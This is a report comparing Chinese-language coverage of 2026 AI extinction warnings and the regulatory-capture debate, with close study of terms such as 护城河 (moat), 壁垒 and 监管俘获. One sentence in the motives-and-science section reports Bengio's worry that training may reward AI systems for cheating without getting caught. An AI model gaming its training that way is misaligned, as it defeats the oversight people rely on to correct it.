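On about 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that people who develop AI sincerely believe it may kill everyone by the end of the decade. Three days later Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. President Trump called such fears a hoax. Ng repeated his 2023 charge the same month, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*.

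The harshest of the Chinese articles is *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (roughly, "Five men put on an 'AI doomsday' play"), by the WeChat account 商隐社 (2026), which the business site 虎嗅 republished on 17 September. It assigns each man a selfish motive. Amodei wants a reputation for safety to raise Anthropic's value before it goes public. Altman needs an excuse to delay taking OpenAI public, and Musk wants the leaders to slow down because he is behind. Of the two who oppose slowing down, Jensen Huang of Nvidia sells the chips, and Trump fears losing both the lead over China and the midterm elections. The writer concedes that the three who want to slow down may be somewhat worried, but not very.

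The article's best evidence is what the companies did. It reports that OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024 and later removed the word "safely" from its mission, and that Anthropic gave up a condition under which it would have paused training. These retreats count against the companies' warnings but do not prove that their leaders never believed them, because leaders who fear AI may also give way when competitors refuse to stop.

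The article's argument against the danger itself is much weaker. It claims that debate could not solve a threat that could really end humanity within decades, so any threat that debate can solve was never doomsday. By that reasoning, nuclear war was never a danger either, since governments have negotiated treaties that reduce it. The article also objects that nobody can disprove the risk. Ng had made a similar complaint about proving a negative, but he then broke the risk into steps that people could investigate one by one.

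凤凰网科技's *科技巨头向你兜售AI末日或AI助手，别忘了他们都在做生意* (2026) says that the companies selling AI doom and those selling AI assistants are all doing business. The article, dated 23 September, summarises a piece by Alistair Barr of Business Insider and is as even-handed as the original. It says a coordinated slowdown would give the leading companies a chance to shape regulation in their favour and an excuse if their models disappointed. It also notes that Mark Zuckerberg had praised AI's future while preparing to launch his own assistant. But it adds, under a heading that says both sides have a point, that commercial interests do not make the arguments irrelevant and that AI without restraints would carry serious risks.

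The two articles disagree about who gains from a slowdown. 商隐社 explains Musk's support by saying that a slowdown helps the company that is behind, while 凤凰网科技 reports that a common pace helps the leaders far more than those chasing them. Either could be right about a particular plan. But if leaders and laggards both have a selfish reason to support a slowdown, their support is not evidence of selfishness.

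虎嗅's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026), which the site republished from the technology account APPSO on 10 September, gives more weight to sincerity. It reports that Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, gave up his shares in the company by resigning about two months before they were due to vest. He said this left him with no reason to inflate the company's value. Within days, six other people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported his warning. Coxon's sacrifice resembles Hinton's departure from Google and is limited as evidence in the same way.

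APPSO also explains why people who worry about AI keep building it. Some think they can do more good by staying to supervise it, and others trust their own company more than its competitors. These motives would explain much of the conduct that 商隐社 treats as hypocrisy. The article also cites a 2024 study in *AI and Ethics*, which found that talk of extinction can steer public debate towards the interests of a few companies and crowd out present problems such as fraud and discrimination. It advises readers to ask for independent evaluators and for protection for employees who report dangers, which would be useful whether or not the companies are sincere.

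虎嗅 published both articles within a week, so neither can stand for the site's own opinion.

*AI真的会毁灭人类吗？“AI教父们”接连发声* (董静, 2026), an article on the financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports the warnings without any accusation of lobbying. According to its summary, Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. In the text, a BBC interviewer asks whether the chance is more than 10%, and Hinton answers only that 10% is not "unreasonable", so the summary makes his warning stronger than he did. Near the end, Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, says that large companies pursuing artificial general intelligence, with which he competes, should not dominate the writing of the rules. His view is close to the claim about concentrated power.

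| Item | Date | Headline in English | Main claim | Writer's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelo | 8 June 2026 | AI "godfather" LeCun warns that CEOs' talk of AI job losses is "extremely destructive" | Executives exaggerate out of self-interest | Reports LeCun's view |
| Web3天空之城 | 8 September 2026 | Andrew Ng reveals the AI industry: why do leading companies create panic? | Companies create fear | Takes the charge as fact in the headline |
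| APPSO, on 虎嗅 | 10 September 2026 | Seven AI experts warn in four days: could AI wipe out humanity? (shortened) | Those who warn are sincere | Wants safeguards that outsiders can check |
| 董静 | September 2026 | Will AI really destroy humanity? The "AI godfathers" speak out | The danger is real | Reports the warnings |
| 商隐社, on 虎嗅 | 17 September 2026 | Five men put on an "AI doomsday" play | Both camps are insincere | Against both camps |
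| 凤凰网科技 | 23 September 2026 | Tech giants sell you AI doom or AI assistants, but remember they are all doing business | Both camps have commercial motives | Both have a point |

The first two rows concern LeCun and Ng themselves. *AI“教父”杨立昆警告:CEO们宣扬AI失业论“极具破坏性”* (Angelo, 2026), a *Fortune* article in Chinese, quotes LeCun telling people not to listen to chief executives because they are driven by self-interest and need to play up the power of what they sell. He was talking mainly about forecasts of mass unemployment, but he also mentioned students who had become depressed because they believed AI would cause extinction. The second row is a video, *吴恩达揭秘AI行业：为何头部公司制造恐慌？* (2026), that the self-media account Web3天空之城 posted on Sina. The question in its headline, why leading companies create panic, presupposes that they do.

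In 2023 LeCun and Ng accused companies of seeking laws that would keep out open models. The Chinese articles of 2026 that question the companies' motives are mostly about marketing. 商隐社 calls doomsday talk a marketing tool (营销工具) and attributes it to share sales, and LeCun's remarks in *Fortune* are about making products seem powerful. Only 凤凰网科技's summary clearly includes the companies' hope for favourable regulation, a point it took from an American article. The marketing accusation does not depend on the 2023 proposals, because a company can exaggerate to raise its share price without any licensing law.

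### Motives, science and the appeal of LeCun and Ng

In English, the quarrel soon moved beyond motives. By late November 2023, according to Marcus in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, Hinton, LeCun, Ng and Tegmark were arguing over whether deep learning understands anything, as well as how to regulate it. 商隐社, by contrast, says at the start that the debate has nothing to do with technology or ethics, and presents it as a play about five men. 董静 explains some of the science, though, including Bengio's worry that training may reward systems for cheating without getting caught. Searches found nothing by the specialist outlet 量子位 on the 2023 quarrel, so it is unclear whether its later articles on LeCun and Hinton mark a shift from motives to science or personalities.

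Ng was once chief scientist of Baidu's AI group, and LeCun worked for Meta, whose open models gave Chinese developers an alternative to OpenAI's closed ones. These connections might help the two men find an audience in China, but no source found here shows that either led a Chinese editor to choose them, and the 2026 articles only partly support the idea. Web3天空之城 put Ng's name in the headline without explaining who he was, and two more of its recent videos were also about him, one on language models and learning and the other on small teams. His name evidently attracts viewers whatever the subject, perhaps because of Baidu or perhaps because of his online courses, for which he is equally known. *Fortune*'s Chinese article introduces LeCun as Meta's former head of AI and a founder of deep learning, which is how an American reader would know him.

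Fame also helps those who warn of extinction, since 华尔街见闻 promoted Hinton's and Bengio's warnings by calling them "godfathers", the same title *Fortune* gave LeCun. If Chinese writers were drawn to LeCun's argument mainly by an interest in open models, they would probably stress the claim that regulation would suppress those models, but the 2026 articles hardly stress it. By then, however, Chinese companies were publishing strong open models of their own and no longer depended on Meta's, so a reason editors may have had in 2023 to care about LeCun's argument had largely disappeared.

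## The Chinese word for moat in writing about AI and regulation

Chinese business writers were using 护城河 (moat) well before Sernau's memo appeared in May 2023, so the memo could at most have extended the word to AI models. It is harder to establish whether Chinese writers then called AI regulation a moat for large companies, as Techdirt had in English. Searches found one clear case, from October 2026, and several texts that make much the same accusation in other words.

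### From city walls to shares

The online dictionary 汉典 gives examples of 护城河 in its literal sense of a defensive moat, including those in Nanjing, Xi'an and Beijing's Forbidden City, and one in Jinan that is now a park.

Daniel traced the business sense of "moat" to Warren Buffett and quoted a 1999 *Fortune* article, but Buffett had used the image long before then. *Economic Moat*, an entry on Barry Popik's word-history site, has him in 1985 praising businesses with very large moats full of crocodiles, sharks and piranhas. Buffett saw a moat as a good thing because an investor wants to own the business it protects.

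In May 2018, *Fortune*'s Chinese edition used 护城河 (moat) in Wieczner (2018), *为何马斯克和巴菲特突然为糖果公司打起嘴仗*, an article about a quarrel between Buffett and Elon Musk over the sweet company See's Candies. Musk had told analysts “我觉得护城河很差劲” ("I think moats are lame"). He argued that an army whose only defence is a moat will not last long, and that what matters is the pace of innovation. Buffett conceded that technology had made moats harder to defend, but thought some were stronger than ever and doubted that Musk could take on See's, which he owned. The article puts 护城河 in quotation marks at first and explains that it means a company's competitive advantage, which suggests that the writer or translator expected some readers not to know the term.

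This one article shows that the business sense existed in Chinese five years before the memo, though not how common it was. It also shows that Chinese readers could already have met the idea that fast innovation makes moats useless, which is close to what Sernau later argued about open source.

Chinese readers could learn the theory in more detail from a translated book by Pat Dorsey, former head of stock research at the investment firm Morningstar. A summary by the newsletter allenscashflow lists five kinds of 護城河: intangible assets, switching costs, network effects, cost advantages and scale. The summary is undated and uses traditional characters, the standard form in Taiwan and Hong Kong, so it is weak evidence about the mainland before 2023.

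Investors writing in English had also counted regulation as a moat long before anyone proposed licences for AI. Medical Economics' *Wide Moat Investing* (2012) listed "regulatory complexities" with patents and brand names as protection against competitors. *How to identify companies with moats*, by the fund manager VanEck, includes regulatory licences among intangible assets, the first of Dorsey's five kinds of moat. A Chinese writer who knew this theory could call an AI licence a moat without having heard of Altman's testimony or Techdirt's article.

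### Three uses in writing about AI

In writing about AI, 护城河 can mean an ordinary commercial or technical advantage, whether the writer is claiming or denying that one exists, or it can mean an advantage created by regulation.

The best dated example found of 护城河 meaning an ordinary advantage describes workers rather than a company. A post on the Chinese portal NetEase from about September 2026 has the heading “人类的护城河：上下文优势” ("Humans' moat: the advantage in context"). Searches found no dated Chinese text that uses 护城河 for an AI company's technology or customers. Such texts probably exist and the searches missed them, since this use follows so directly from Buffett's use of "moat".

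The chapter on business in the 2023 China Open Source Report quotes the memo directly to describe the absence of an advantage. Investors at the venture capital firm 云启资本 wrote the chapter for the open-source association 开源社. It says that strong open models led a Google researcher to exclaim “我们没有护城河，OpenAI 也没有” ("we have no moat, and neither does OpenAI"). The two English summaries on BestHub seemed to translate this same Chinese title. The chapter refers to models released in December 2023, so the investors finished it at least seven months after the leak.

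The investors wrongly give Meta's LLaMA 2 as the main example of the models that impressed Sernau. He was writing about the first LLaMA; Meta released LLaMA 2 in July 2023, after the memo. The mistake suggests that the sentence had become a slogan that people could attach to whichever open model was newest. The investors use it here to praise open source, in which their firm invests, and not to discuss regulation.

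*一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈玉立, 2026), which 虎嗅 published on 18 October, uses 护城河 (“moat”) for an advantage created by regulation. The article is about a bill that Anthropic had drafted and privately given to members of Congress. One of the key points above the text is that the draft would raise compliance costs and strengthen large companies' moat (“抬高合规成本，强化大公司护城河”).

According to the article, the rules would cover only companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. The five companies that qualify are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. They could adapt most cheaply, whereas a newcomer that met these criteria would have to add a safety team, outside evaluations and a reporting system. 陈玉立 compares this to buying an outrageously expensive admission ticket (门票).

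That depends on the price. For a newcomer spending $1 billion a year on research, the illustrative $2 million licence discussed earlier would equal only 0.2% of that budget, so compliance would have to cost far more to keep such a company out. A better reason to speak of a moat, given in another of the key points, is that government buyers could copy the draft's requirements into their tenders. Anthropic already has the procedures, so it would then find it easier to win contracts.

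Even this example does not show that the memo or Techdirt influenced 陈玉立. The article also discusses Anthropic's preparations to go public, and 护城河 is an ordinary word in writing on that subject. An editor, rather than 陈玉立, may have written the phrase, since it appears in the key points.

### The rival words

**监管俘获** (regulatory capture), unlike a moat, is an accusation about who shaped a rule. A dispute between David Sacks and Anthropic's Dario Amodei shows why that matters. 高雅 (2026) reported the dispute for the business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai) on 19 August in *分散还是集中？硅谷AI监管之争日渐激烈*, under the subheading “监管俘获”之争 (the dispute over regulatory capture).

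Amodei had complained in a long post that some people in Silicon Valley treated all regulation as regulatory capture. He wrote that Anthropic's policies favoured smaller competitors, and gave the exemptions in California's SB 53 as an example. He also argued that impartial procedures tie power to rules instead of individuals.

Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the White House's council of advisers on technology, replied on 17 August that critics objected only to an industry using rules to build walls. He used the economist George Stigler's definition of regulatory capture, in which an industry dominates the rules because it has concentrated interests and ample resources, while the public is too scattered to resist. As evidence, Sacks pointed to Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials, its large government affairs department and its network of friendly organisations.

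The exemptions are good evidence against the claim that the rules are a moat, but weaker evidence against Sacks's charge, because a company can shape a rule that exempts small rivals. Amodei's argument about impartial procedures comes closer to rebutting the charge, but it works only if the company has not written the procedures to suit itself.

**垄断** (monopoly) can result from either capture or a moat. *“真希望谷歌把他们碾碎”* (InfoQ, 2026), a 1 December article carried by the news site 凤凰网, quotes an internet user who accused Anthropic of using public alarm to secure a federal charter like a bank's. The user added that Anthropic and OpenAI did not want to compete with Google, open source or China until they had become 受联邦保护的垄断企业 (federally protected monopolies). Critics made a similar accusation against Altman in 2023. But the user was apparently replying to Amodei in English, so 垄断 may simply be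 InfoQ's translation of "monopoly".

The word can also point towards the opposite remedy. In *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设*, a 2025 paper on competition law, 陈兵 and 董思琰 find 结构性垄断 (structural monopoly) in the market for general-purpose models and recommend preventive antitrust rules, whereas the American critics expected state action to create a monopoly. A blogger's essay of December 2023, which appeared in English as *Big Tech’s AI: Trapped in Monopoly*, takes a user's perspective. The blogger ran models at home partly because the online ones refused certain requests.

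壁垒 (barrier) originally meant a rampart, so it is a military term like 护城河 (moat), but it can also refer to obstacles that no competitor put up. In January 2025, Xinmin Weekly (2025) urged China's AI industry to break through technical 壁垒, meaning problems it had yet to solve.

**门槛** is literally a door sill. The open-source report uses it many times for obstacles that open models lower, such as the cost of starting a business. In 陈玉立's article it is the line in Anthropic's draft above which the rules apply. A search for the word would return both uses, and the difference matters in a debate about licences because a high legal threshold exempts small companies, while a high entry cost keeps them out.

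Other writers used none of these terms. *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (心怡, 2026), a WeChat article that 虎嗅 republished on 30 July, is about how AI companies can build an advantage when their models are almost equally good. The possible advantages include control of the channels that bring in users, business customers who would find it expensive to leave, and a say over the rules (规则话语权). An investor would call these moats, but the summary says that leading closed-model companies are trying to lock in their advantage through regulation.

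华尔街见闻's *美国正一步步走向“封禁开源模型”？*, an undated summary of the American podcast *All-In*, describes a fear that common safety standards would exclude open models and let the leading companies dominate the rules. 佘 (2026), in *奉劝Anthropic：闭海无边，开源是岸*, quotes the investor Bill Gurley accusing Anthropic of protecting its commercial interests by not signing a letter in support of open weights.

A 钛媒体 headline, *讽刺：Anthropic求监管，第一个被监管“反噬”*, calls it ironic that Anthropic sought regulation and was the first company to suffer from it. This differs from the view that regulation helps the company asking for it.

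The table shows how each text words the accusation that companies want rules, or limits on open models, for their own benefit.

| Date | Text | Whose argument | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2026 | 佘 | Gurley | Protecting its own commercial interests (维护自身商业利益) |
| 30 July 2026 | 心怡, on 虎嗅 | The writer's | Locking in an advantage through regulation (通过监管锁定优势) |
| 19 August 2026 | 高雅, in 第一财经 | Sacks | 监管俘获; building walls (筑墙) |
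| About 1 September 2026 | NetEase post | Andrew Ng | 监管俘获; 壁垒 |
| 18 October 2026 | 陈玉立, on 虎嗅 | The writer's | 护城河; admission ticket (门票) |
| 1 December 2026 | InfoQ | An internet user | 垄断 |
| Undated | 华尔街见闻 | *All-In* podcast | A system whose rules leading companies dominate |

Two of these seven texts use 监管俘获 (regulatory capture), only when reporting an American's accusation of it, and both add the English term in brackets. Chinese writers use 护城河 (moat) without explanation when they make the argument themselves. This may be because 监管俘获 still seems foreign to Chinese readers, while 护城河 no longer does. But seven texts are too few to establish a pattern, and none of the dated ones is from before July 2026.

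### The NetEase post on Andrew Ng

The NetEase post is the most useful of the seven because it prints much of Ng's English beside the Chinese, so a reader can often tell which words were Ng's. The post, *吴恩达最新播客* by the self-media account 互联网思想 (2026), summarises an interview that Ng gave to the podcast *Silicon Valley Girl* on 28 August. It has an overview, a longer summary and chronological notes.

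Ng repeated in the interview his 2023 charge that a handful of leading companies had spread fear to obtain regulations and "create an unfair playing field that favors incumbents". He also used the phrase "regulatory capture", so 监管俘获 is a straightforward translation.

The word 壁垒 ("barrier") came from the Chinese writer, or from someone whose summary the writer used, and not from Ng. The full translation of Ng's answer renders "unfair playing field" almost word for word, as 不公平竞争环境. But the overview says that the companies are building 壁垒 and suppressing open source, and the longer summary says that they are creating competitive 壁垒 to suit themselves.

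The Chinese text also uses 护城河 ("moat"), although the word "moat" does not appear in the English quotations. Ng said that people have a "context advantage" over AI because they know things nobody has written down, such as the look on a customer's face. He called it a long-term advantage that no one would remove within a few years. The Chinese notes translate the phrase literally as 上下文优势, while the overview and a heading in the summary call it people's 护城河.

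The post calls the companies' advantage a 壁垒 and the workers' advantage a 护城河, although Ng's quoted words did not dictate either metaphor. One possible reason for the difference is tone. Buffett made the moat something to admire, and the post encourages readers to develop their own, whereas it presents the companies' barrier as unfair. Tone cannot be the whole explanation, though, because 陈玉立 used 护城河 in an accusation.

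This post is a counterexample to the simple account in which the memo made 护城河 a fashionable word in AI and Chinese writers then extended it to regulation. If that were the general habit, one would expect the post to apply the word to regulation, since its accusation covers incumbents, regulation and open models, but it doesn't. It is a better counterexample than an article that never mentions moats, because its writer plainly knew the word, while the writer of such an article might not have thought of it.

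But one counterexample cannot show what most writers did. The post took its main term from Ng's phrase, so it had less need for a metaphor. It also appeared more than three years after the memo, which makes it poor evidence about 2023, when the memo's influence should have been strongest. A writer could easily have adopted the regulatory sense in 2023 and dropped it later.

It is also unclear whose vocabulary the post represents. It credits details to a report by Tencent and to other people's notes on the podcast. The text also contains a stray remark that a quotation has reached 313 characters, over a limit of 300, which looks like a message from writing software. If a language model wrote the summary, the word 壁垒 reflects the model's training data more than any decision by a Chinese editor.

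### Robin Li and his critics in 2024

Baidu's Robin Li and supporters of open models argued about commercial advantage, so 护城河 would have suited their debate well. The accounts found for this report do not show that either side used the word.

Li had already argued that a few models were enough. In November 2023, *李彦宏:不断重复开发大模型是极大浪费*, an article in *Fortune*'s Chinese edition, reported a speech he gave in Shenzhen. He said that the AI era needed about a million applications but not a hundred large models, and that repeatedly building the same kind of model was a great waste (浪费). He also compared a large model to an operating system on which other developers depend, which an investor would recognise as a moat, although Li's complaint was about waste.

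Li discussed open source in a speech to Baidu's staff on 11 April 2024. *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu’s Li Says* (Liu, 2024) reports his argument that only closed models could earn enough to pay for computing power and talented people. He added that outsiders do not really build Llama together, as they do Linux, because Meta remains its main developer. He said the "core competitiveness" of AI entrepreneurs lay in applications. The quoted phrase probably translates 核心竞争力, a stock phrase in Chinese business writing and another alternative to 护城河.

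By September, in another internal speech, Li expected the gap between models to widen. Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024) reports that he thought market share mattered more than a time lead over competitors.

Li's critics responded mainly with arguments about cost and control. Caixin's *In Depth* (2024), which covered Zhou Hongyi's attack on Li, describes a designer in Zhejiang who found closed models too expensive and risky and switched to an open one from Alibaba. Alibaba benefited too, because free models help it sell cloud services. Some observers worried about dependence on Baidu's tools, which in Dorsey's terms is a switching cost and so would be a moat for Baidu.

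These three reports from 2024 are in English, so "core competitiveness" or "dependency" could translate several Chinese expressions. Even if the original speeches used 护城河, that would add little support to the story of adoption. Li and Zhou were arguing about products, not government permission, so they would have been using the word in Buffett's ordinary sense.

### What a proper test would need

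A researcher could test the story of adoption by counting uses of 护城河 in a fixed set of outlets with complete archives, such as 机器之心, 量子位, 36氪, 虎嗅 and 澎湃. The count would have to start well before 2023. An ordinary search engine would not be enough, because a rise in results might only mean that more pages from 2023 survive online.

The researcher would then remove reposts, keeping the earliest copy of each article and recording who wrote it.

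Monthly counts of articles containing 护城河 would show the long trend, but they should be expressed as a share of all AI articles published that month. Suppose the outlets published 1,000 AI articles in April 2023, of which 20 contained the term, and 3,000 in May, of which 45 did. The count would more than double while the share fell from 2% to 1.5%. For May itself, the researcher would need daily counts to separate the effect of the memo, which appeared on the 4th, from that of Altman's testimony on the 16th.

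Finally, people would have to read each use of 护城河 and code its sense, since software that counts characters cannot reliably tell whether the word refers to a park in Jinan, a company's patents or a licence. Two readers should code the same articles separately and compare their answers. They should also note whether each text translates an English source that uses the word "moat", and code 监管俘获 (regulatory capture), 壁垒 (barrier), 门槛 (threshold) and 垄断 (monopoly) the same way wherever a writer argues that rules protect large companies.

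The results could distinguish between the explanations. If the memo led writers to apply the word to AI companies, statements that these companies have no moat should become more common after 4 May. If the licensing dispute produced the regulatory sense, that sense should be rare before 16 May and spread afterwards. If the regulatory sense came from investment writing, it should already appear before 2023 in articles about banks, payment companies and other businesses that need a permit.
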